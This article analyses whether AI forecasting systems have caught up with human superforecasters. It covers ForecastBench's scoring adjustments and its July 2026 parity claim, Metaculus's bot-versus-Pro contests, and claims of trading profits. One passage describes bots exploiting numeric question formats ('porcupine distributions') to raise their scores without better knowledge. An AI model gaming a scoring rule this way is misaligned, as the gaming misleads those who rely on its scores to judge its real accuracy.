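Human forecasters can also use AI. For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited people online and analysed the forecasts of 991 of them. In November 2023, participants predicted six numbers for the end of the year, including a US share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar's value in roubles.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the principles of superforecasting. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model that had been told not to make forecasts. Compared with the control group, average errors were 24% lower with the first chatbot and 28% lower with the second.

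Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped even though its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, its estimate of migrant arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. The researchers suggest that talking through a forecast with a capable model may help people even if its advice is poor. A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, may also explain the result. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and guessed far too low, while users of the bad assistant gave much higher numbers, which were closer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

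These gains might not apply to expert forecasters. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and the researchers judged their skill from only a few short questions. The researchers found no sign that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, but they could not identify excellent forecasters. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the 24% and 28% are improvements over people with a weak assistant, not over people working alone. The effect on crowds was unclear. People using the bad assistant had the most accurate median forecasts across all six questions, but the least accurate once the Bitcoin question was removed.

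Still, the experiment used a 2023 model with no web access, and forecasters now have much better ones. Metaculus's Pros use language models too, so a contest between bots and Pros is partly a contest between AI alone and people with AI. The human score may rise as the models improve. But the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, so they can't reflect help from newer models.

Schoenegger and colleagues thought that this advantage for people might be temporary, as it was in chess. By their account, humans were much stronger than computers until 1994, and for about a decade afterwards a human partner could still improve a computer's play. After 2004, computers were much stronger than people. If forecasting follows the same course, people who edit an AI's forecast will eventually make it worse more often than not.

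## The ForecastBench parity claim of July 2026

ForecastBench's human baseline comes from a single experiment. In July 2024, Karger and colleagues had 39 superforecasters spend nine days on a set of 200 questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the general public's median and 0.122 for the best language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same questions. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters, who had made no new forecasts since the experiment. The leading AI systems had answered none of the 2024 questions, so the claim depends on how the institute compares forecasters who answered different questions.

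### How a round works

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of protests. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example from September 2025, which asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Metaculus is not a market, but the institute treats its crowd forecast as a price.

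The program picks the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. AI teams receive them at midnight on the due date and have 24 hours to submit, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). Each market question comes with its price on the day the program picked it, which is ten days old by the deadline. The superforecasters saw such prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

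ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline board tests ordinary models without tools or market prices. The July claim concerns the tournament board, which allows search, extra training, combinations of models and any other method a team wants to try. New entries appear only after 50 days, so that enough of their questions can resolve first.

The overall score is a plain average of the dataset score and the market score. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions but only 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question. The 521 are also weaker evidence than 521 unrelated questions would be, because only about 110 of the original 200 questions were dataset questions, and the benchmark asks about the same statistic on up to eight dates and counts each date separately.

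### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

To compare forecasters across rounds, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on it. For market questions on the tournament board, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13, where a negative score means the forecast beat the market. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.083 and the market 0.100, for an adjusted score of −0.017. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, so that the published figure looks like an ordinary Brier score.

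Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty at the same time. In a simplified example, model A scores 0.15 in the first round and 0.20 in the second. If its skill hasn't changed, the second round was 0.05 harder. Superforecasters who scored 0.10 in the first round and a newer model that scored 0.15 in the second would then count as equal, although they never answered the same question.

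The method's weak point is its assumption that model A's skill stayed the same. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse in the second round even if the questions are no harder. The method would then overestimate the second round's difficulty and overrate the newer model. To limit this, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data are more than a year old. No single model can therefore connect 2024 with 2026, so the comparison relies on a series of models, and each step adds some error.

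The market adjustment needs no such chain, but it assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. If markets have become more accurate, the adjustment understates the newer AI systems' relative performance, and if they have become less accurate, it overstates it. Dominus also checked a related problem: forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

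The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. The ranking by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by ordinary Brier score. The adjustment therefore makes the ranking much more accurate, but it may not be precise enough to separate two forecasters near the top of the table.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the institute adopted the scale behind Harford's figures, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and named it the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains how to read it. The superforecasters' Brier score at the time, 0.086, gives an index of 70.6. A forecaster who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't would get the same score. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone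 who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would have favored the correct outcome every time, but would have an index of 51.

The post also said that the index is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts. A reader pointed out that this is wrong. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance in percentage points between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. The mistake doesn't affect the leaderboard, because the institute averages the Brier scores and then converts the average to the index, which doesn't change the ranking.

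### The shrinking gap

In October 2025, the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had dropped from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues noted that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had scored 0.131. They returned to the disagreement between Tyler Cowen and Nate Silver about when AI would match top forecasters, and judged Cowen's shorter estimate more accurate.

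They also reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones, because it mostly copied the prices in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

By January 2026, outside teams had entered the tournament, and two of them shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Elon Musk's company xAI simply gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, let it search the web and run calculations, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting start-up, built a longer process in which models broke each question into smaller ones, searched for news, filtered the results and made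 several forecasts, which another model then reviewed and combined.

For market questions, Cassi's system also compared its forecast with the market price, and if the two were far apart, a language model reconsidered the forecast. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its remaining distance from the superforecasters.

With each update, the institute extended the trend in a straight line to estimate when AI would catch up.

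| Update | Gap | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.017 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 2.7 points | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The last two rows use the same forecasts. Their dates differ by two months only because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues warned that the lines are based on a few leading models over about two years, and that the intervals don't account for a change in the pace of progress.

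Forecasters expected AI to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a third, preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions and admits new entries after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April that three of the four had fallen back as more questions resolved. On the tournament board's market questions, the superforecasters still led the highest-scoring AI, 80.3 index points to 75.8.

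### What the institute claimed

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters' median. It was responding to Astral Codex Ten's declaration earlier that month that the AI superforecasters had arrived. Cassi's system was the best of the group, which also included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Alur and colleagues had made the same claim about their own system in 2025, but they relied on a backtest, while the Institute used live forecasts.

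The evidence is in a footnote, which gives a one-sided p-value for the superforecasters' lead over each system: 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

These numbers support the claim to different degrees. A p-value of 0.41 means the human lead was only about a quarter of its standard error, so there was hardly any gap. The xAI and Google DeepMind systems were about one standard error behind. A gap that size could easily arise by chance, but it is also what one would expect if they were slightly worse than the superforecasters. The institute didn't set a margin within which it would count two forecasters as equal, so the tests show only that it found no clear difference between them.

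Selection also favors the AI side, because the claim concerns the best few of the AI developers' hundreds of leaderboard entries, while the superforecasters have only one entry. A participant in the institute's February survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another participant thought the standard was demanding and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

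The institute cautioned that its last superforecaster forecasts dated from 2024 and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. It also said that results could shift as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so it considered the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

The institute made a stronger claim about dataset questions. AI had matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. The top three came from the company Torchcast. The institute judged from its own checks that early rankings were fairly stable, although what had happened to Google DeepMind's entries in the spring suggested that some of the 17 might drop back.

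### The lead on market questions

The institute gave most weight to Cassi's system ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. No AI had done this before, though one anonymous entry had now done it too. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because many require judgment about unusual events and can't be answered from a data series.

The superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although neither their two-year-old forecasts nor the market's error on those questions had changed. Dominus traced the fall to the last step of the adjustment, in which the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions. That average had risen by 37% in four months, which lowered everyone's index. Undoing this step gives each forecaster's score relative to the market price on the due date, and a negative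 score means the forecaster did better than the market.

| Market questions | Index, April | Relative to market, April | Index, August | Relative to market, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | −0.017 | 75.6 | −0.017 |
| Best AI system named | 75.8 | +0.002 | 76.6 | −0.022 |
| Market price | 76.3 | 0 | 72.3 | 0 |

The AI improvement was therefore real. In April the best AI was slightly less accurate than the market, and by August Cassi's system was clearly more accurate. The same calculation undermines Good Judgment's statement that the AI's error on market questions in April was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. At August's average difficulty, the same gap in forecasting skill would have produced an error about 33% larger.

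But Cassi led the superforecasters by only 0.0047 Brier points, and the confidence intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012. Timing alone might account for the lead. Cassi's system searched for news on the due date, while the superforecasters worked over nine days, so any forecast they made early and never revised was at a disadvantage. Over 3,175 market questions, the price on the due date was more accurate than the price ten days earlier by 0.0076, so a few days of fresher news can improve accuracy by as much as Cassi's whole lead.

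### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment answered on 24 July with *Not So Fast*, which compared ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters had left two years earlier. AI developers keep entering better systems, while the human score still dates from July 2024. The institute had admitted this, but Good Judgment complained that most readers would never reach the caveats.

The age of the human forecasts matters because of the long chain of comparisons, and because matching the superforecasters of 2024 is a weaker claim than matching those of 2026 if newer AI tools have made superforecasters more accurate. It didn't in itself put the 2024 group at a disadvantage, since they answered questions about their own near future with the news of the time.

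Good Judgment's objection that the superforecasters worked largely alone needs some qualification, as does its April statement that they "did not work in teams". About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues moved the participants into a group stage, where they could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question and take on extra ones. This was still far from Good Judgment's usual method, since each question had about eight forecasts on average and some had only three. A basic commission from the company involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, who keep updating their forecasts as news arrives. A well-organized team could probably have done better than the baseline, although nobody has measured by how much.

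Good Judgment objected that many market questions are really dataset questions. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain most of the information a forecaster needs to answer them. Good Judgment would have taken its questions from people with decisions to make. It had also argued in April that the dataset questions had become an open-book exam, because developers can now study the templates and sources, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

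These are good reasons not to treat a ForecastBench score as a measure of geopolitical judgment. They don't account for the result on ForecastBench, since the superforecasters faced the same two kinds of question. Half of the market questions are also nearly settled, with prices already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

The most serious objection was that the top systems might be copying market prices. Good Judgment brought up GPT-4.5's copying, which the July post didn't mention, and wrote that it "remains entirely unexplored" whether the top systems forecast independently. The *Financial Times* test, in which an AI relied on market trackers and only matched the market, seemed to support this suspicion. However, GPT-4.5 was no longer among the leaders by July, and the institute had explained in January that Cassi's system deliberately checked its forecasts against the market.

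Good Judgment added that in its own client work, admittedly a small sample, it had not found language models that matched its superforecasters. It also cited Metaculus's statement that its Pro forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. That statement is out of date, because the Pros' lead in the summer 2026 contest that Wilson reported was too small to distinguish from chance.

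### The copier line

On 21 August, Dominus examined how well a forecaster would score by copying prices. A forecaster who submits the displayed price adds nothing of their own, so that forecaster's score is a natural baseline. Dominus calls it the copier line and puts it at 70.9 on the Brier Index, as of 11 August. A forecaster who submitted the newer price from the due date would have scored 72.3.

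Of the 273 published entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the displayed price and 239 scored no better than the newer price. In the institute's own test runs, its standard models scored 51.5 without the displayed price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price unchanged.

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The calculation uses the adjusted score, which compares forecasters with the newer price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price they "were handed". Someone who copied the displayed price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, and might count among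 the 442. The number that did significantly worse than the price they saw is probably somewhat lower.

The two entries that came close to beating the market were the two in the July dispute. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' median had one of 0.017. Either result would be significant if it were the only test. But with 527 tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by chance, and the best would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001 to be significant after correction for multiple tests. About 90 entries had results compatible with no difference from the market. Two of them appeared to beat it, which is about as many as would be expected by chance if none had a real advantage.

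Dominus argues that it is fair to judge the superforecasters and Cassi's system without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start and were not picked for their results. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute named in July for ranking first on the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions. The correction is meant to account for that kind of selection. On this evidence, the superforecasters probably did improve on the market price, and Cassi's system may well have.

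If so, Cassi's system wasn't just copying the market price, since a copy can't beat the original, and it couldn't have achieved this result by fetching the newer price. However, its score measures how well it improves on a market price, which is a different skill from forecasting without one. The superforecasters' score measures the same thing, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how either would do on a question that no market has priced.

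Other high-ranking entries stay much closer to the market. One anonymous system among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. Dominus notes that this doesn't prove the systems copied the market, because two good forecasters will often agree, especially when the answer is nearly certain.

### Waiting for a new human round

Some readers took the July post as a sign of a real change. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thought they were close, but still took "parity" to mean only that the institute could not tell the models and the best human forecasters apart.

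The institute had promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. By early December, no results from the round had appeared. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which Alexander published on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still used the July post as its ForecastBench evidence.

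Good Judgment expects little from the new round, which it fears will "merely reset the clock", but that depends on the design. Having superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions in the same week would remove the need for the chain of comparisons and so settle much of the argument about the 2024 baseline. The objection about teams will remain if the superforecasters again work mostly alone on a large number of questions. Two years after the first round, a third of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had still not produced a usable result, so the first scores from the new round will come mainly from short-term questions about data series.

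## Live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters

ForecastBench relies on a long chain of comparisons because its superforecasters and its current AI systems never answered the same questions. Metaculus compares bots and Pro forecasters directly by giving them the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes. It has published results for six seasons of this contest since July 2024, first as AI Benchmarking and now as FutureEval. The Pros beat the bots in all six, but their lead almost disappeared in 2026.

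### How FutureEval works

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main tournament runs every four months with $50,000 in prizes, and anyone who builds a bot can enter.

1. Each week, Metaculus launched a new set of questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. It released one every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer.
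2. It drew 100 of the season's 327 questions at random for ten Pros, who answered them in a private tournament. The other 227 went only to the bots.
3. The bot-only questions served as a qualifying round. Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their total peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants on each question, and put the top ten in the bot team.
4. It combined the ten bots' forecasts on each shared question into one, and did the same for the Pros. On yes-or-no questions, the team forecast was the median. On questions about a number, where each forecaster gives a probability for every possible value, it was the average of the ten.
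5. It calculated the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pro team on the 99 shared questions that had a clear answer, and averaged the results.

Ranking by total score rewards bots for answering more questions. FutureSearch's bot had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

### Six seasons of results

A negative score means that the Pros did better.

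| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value that Wilson reported.

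For the first season, Metaculus' *Can AI outpredict humans?* compared ten professional forecasters with nine of the 55 bots on 113 questions and found the professionals significantly better (p = 0.036). By the fourth season, Metaculus had much stronger evidence that the professionals were ahead (p = 0.00001).

The bots seemed to get worse over those four seasons, even though language models were improving quickly. Some of the apparent decline was probably noise. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout, and all four intervals include that figure. The questions also changed in early 2025, when Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions, and the bots did badly on them. In the April–June season they scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −14.8 on yes-or-no ones.

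The improvement by spring 2026 is about 19 points, four times its standard error, which is much too large to be explained by chance. In spring the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the Pros did, up from about 82% in the April–June 2025 season. Metaculus's series has no Pro comparison for fall 2025, so it doesn't show when the bots caught up.

Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap, but the results of one of Metaculus's own bots indicate that the other bots did improve. The simple bot that came second in the April–June 2025 season used OpenAI's o3 model. When Metaculus entered an o3 bot again in spring 2026 with much the same prompt, it finished outside the top 20.

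The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it adds only a little evidence. An average of the two, weighted by precision, puts the Pros about one point ahead, give or take three. A human lead of more than about four points is therefore unlikely, whereas the lead in every earlier season was at least twice that.

The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions. The average scores were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. A forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose each event in a group has a 90% chance of happening, and the bots say 90% while the Pros say 95%. The Pros will win nine questions in ten, by 5.4 points each, and lose the tenth by 69 points, for an average loss of about two points per question. The 64% might therefore mean only that the Pros were bolder, or it might mean that they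 were better but had a few unlucky misses, and 99 questions are too few to tell which.

### Individual rankings

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In spring, Pros took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2 came tenth and Preseen-Atlas, from the forecasting company Preseen, came 11th, just ahead of the last Pro. Wilson reported that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer. The number of bots had grown from 173 to 274 by then, so it was more likely that some bot would do well by luck.

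Nine Pros beat every bot in spring, yet the Pro and bot teams nearly tied, apparently because combining forecasts helped the bots more. Against the Pro team, the best bot alone scored −4.51, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten bots. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, while the bots worked separately. Sharing their views probably made each Pro more accurate, but it also made their remaining mistakes more alike, so taking the median corrected less.

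The individual rankings are also less certain than they look. The top Pro averaged 25.3 points (95% interval 18.9 to 31.7) and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 (14.4 to 26.5), so their intervals mostly overlap. Ranking by total score also penalizes bots that missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut, another of Preseen's bots, answered 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, although only four Pros had a better average. GreeneiBot2 missed five questions, and nine Pros had both a higher average and a higher total.

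### Unequal conditions

The Pros had three days for each question and could consult one another, while each bot had 90 minutes and worked alone. The bots' shorter time limit was probably less of a handicap than it seems. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take a person a week. For one question in another Metaculus contest, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, which few human forecasters would have done for a single question.

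The timing also gave the bots a small advantage. They forecast during the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three-day window, and Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed. Every bot could search the latest news, while a Pro who had answered on the first day had to come back and check for changes.

Metaculus picked the Pros for their records on its site and the bots for their results in the same season's qualifying round. It didn't use the shared questions to pick either team, so the selection should not bias the match. But the result applies only to a team of the ten best bots out of 173. Customers can't simply buy that team, and those who pick a single system should expect somewhat worse forecasts.

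Numeric questions can favor bots. If the answer must be a whole number but the scoring system allows decimals, a bot can put all its probability on the whole numbers, which raises its score without any better knowledge. People enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen and can't easily do the same. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and changes the question format when it discovers the problem. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst answers, although the human interface prevents such answers too.

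In spring, the bots led only on numeric questions, by 3.47 points. They trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. There were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, ForecastBench and most earlier tests used yes-or-no questions, and the Pros' lead on those was twice their overall lead.

### The July essay

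*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results on 2 September. Scott Alexander's widely read essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had already appeared in Astral Codex Ten in early July. Its conclusion was more cautious than its title, and Alexander judged the best humans and the best bots "too close to clearly tell apart", with the bots perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and the humans very slightly ahead in everything else.

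The evidence included a small trial in which Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, used $8 of credits, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The trial shows that the bots can produce an answer an expert finds reasonable at a tiny fraction of the usual cost, but none of the three forecasts can be checked until 2040.

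Alexander also made a projection from Metaculus's leaderboard of ordinary language models, which showed them approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd. An earlier Metaculus analysis had found that a good scaffold improved accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Adding this to the trend put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July, against 36 for the Pros, with parity about six months away. Alexander noted that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old, and that several people in the field thought it was now too low.

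The essay then turned to two more striking kinds of evidence, a high finish in an open contest and large trading profits.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and military strikes. Bots have risen quickly in its rankings. In June 2025, the best bot came 25th. In the next Cup, a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to finish in the top ten, according to the news report reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third.

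The bots did better in the summer Cup. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning it. According to de Neufville, a bot named laertes led with 661 points on 20 August, while the contest was still running. Two humans followed with 621 and 588 points, then the bots from Cassi and Mantic. Bots held five of the top ten places.

In November, Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI had caught up with the best humans, linking to an Economist article of 16 September about AI beating some of the best human forecasters. That is a weaker claim than beating the best, and a single Cup is poor evidence even for the weaker claim.

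The main problem is that fifty questions are too few to rank closely matched forecasters reliably. On FutureEval's individual leaderboard, every forecaster in the top 20 had a margin of error of at least six points on their average score after 99 questions. With fifty questions, the margin would be about 1.4 times as wide, or at least eight points, but less than seven points separated the best Pro from the worst.

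The changes from one season to the next show how much luck matters. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again by July. Preseen-Chestnut, one of the successful bots in spring, had dropped to 40th. Because of luck, the ranking can't show whether humans or AI are better, but it doesn't follow that they were in a "statistical dead heat", as Alexander inferred from the role of luck.

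Mantic's bot finished in the top ten in summer 2025 and spring 2026, and was fifth in August 2026. Repeated results this high in a field of hundreds are unlikely to be luck, so the bot is almost certainly better than a typical entrant. But most entrants are amateurs, as Metaculus's Ben Wilson warned when the bot first reached the top ten. The same bot came 19th on FutureEval's individual leaderboard in spring 2026, behind all ten Pros.

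Metaculus's own simple bots had middling results in earlier Cups too, when ranked among the people who answered most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one came 37th out of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd out of 42 in the fall.

de Neufville compared the Cup placings to "exhibition results", a modest assessment from someone who works with one of the successful companies. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

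### Trading profits

In the July essay, Alexander reported that a founder of Preseen had told him the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built so that general rises and falls in share prices cancel out. Alexander acknowledged that the stock-market result could be luck but believed both companies.

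Profits have some advantages over test scores as evidence. Traders must commit money before the outcome is known, so knowledge of the outcome can't leak into their forecasts, and someone on the other side of each trade has a reason to get the price right. Profits can also be related to forecasting scores. Suppose a trader believes an event has probability p, and a Yes share, which pays $1 if the event happens, costs m dollars. The trader spends a fraction p of their money on Yes shares and the rest on No shares, which cost 1 − m dollars each. If the event happens, their money is multiplied by p ÷ m. If it doesn't, it is multiplied by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − m). The logarithm of that multiple, times 100, is the trader's head-to-head score against the market price.

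Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, which corresponds to a total score of 1,095 points, or an average of less than 0.4 points per bet over 3,000 bets. If the trader reinvests all the winnings, a tiny advantage repeated many times can produce a huge profit. Fees and limits on bet size would increase the advantage needed, though it could still be small.

Luck is unlikely to produce a profit of this size in an account picked in advance. If prices are fair, betting can't raise a trader's average final balance above the original $35, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the strategy. But if a hundred thousand people gambled small accounts as boldly as possible, one or two might get there by chance. Those are the people everyone would hear about, since a founder who had lost the $35 would have had little reason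 to mention it at a conference.

The stock-market claim is much weaker on this measure. By the same reasoning, a trader with no skill can have up to an 80% chance of a 25% gain by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. Readers can't infer much about skill from the figure without knowing how long FutureSearch traded and what risks it took. Both companies also sell AI forecasts, so they benefit from publicity about their successes.

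Even if the profits are real and came from skill, the skill may not be forecasting. When news breaks that almost settles a question, the first trader to read it can buy at the old price. A bot that pays 60 cents for a share now worth 99 profits from its speed, because a human forecaster with the same article would have given the same probability a few minutes later. Bots can also earn money by trading on price differences for the same bet on two exchanges, which requires no opinion about the event. The founder's account doesn't separate these sources of profit.

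Alexander gave speed and diligence as one reason bots might make so much money without forecasting better than the best humans. A person might need hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, and could then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week.

Traders can also choose their markets, whereas skipping questions hurts a forecaster's standing in a contest. Suppose an AI agrees with the market on 950 questions out of 1,000 and finds 50 on which the price is 50% but the true chance is 60%. Buying Yes on those 50 would have an expected return of 20%. But the AI's average Brier score over all 1,000 questions would be only 0.0005 better than the market's, far too little for ForecastBench or FutureEval to detect.

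Such opportunities are probably most common in thin markets, where few people trade and nobody has much reason to correct a mistake. Beating those prices is much easier than beating a team of Pros. A bettor also can't keep profiting this way indefinitely, because large bets move the price against them. When Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply the money by as much again, the answer was no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

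AI may still have a real advantage in finance, as Alexander suspected, because the field offers so much data. Preseen's bot recently finished ahead of every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. A single contest has the same problems as a single Cup, but at least everyone in this one faced the same questions.

People can beat market prices too, so trading at a profit doesn't show that an AI has passed the best humans. Superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races on the day before the November 2026 US midterms had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The company published this while Alaska was still undecided and calculated that its forecasters would beat Polymarket whoever won there. It has an obvious interest in the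 result, and the 16 races are far from independent. The superforecasters gained by giving Democrats higher chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and a single national swing could account for the party's wins in all three.

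## What a convincing demonstration would need

Some claims about AI forecasting are too vague to test. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja, a co-author of the FiveThirtyNine report, asked whether AIs would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans (working without AI assistance)" at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. That date has passed, but the results of existing contests don't settle the question because FutureEval's Pros use AI, its questions cover much more than geopolitics, and nobody has said how large a difference would be meaningful. A testable claim would be that a named system will beat a particular team of superforecasters by at least one head-to-head point on next year's questions.

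### Rules for the contest

Each of these rules addresses a weakness in an earlier test.

1. Both sides forecast events that haven't happened yet. Even a careful audit of a backtest can miss leaks. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, most claims that bots match the best humans rest on backtests that nobody has reliably reproduced in large live tests.
2. Someone other than the claimant writes the questions and fixes the list before anyone forecasts. Otherwise the claimant can look for a subset on which the system does well. The system should stay fixed too. Metaculus lets entrants change their bots' models and prompts during a season, so its results don't describe any single version of a bot.
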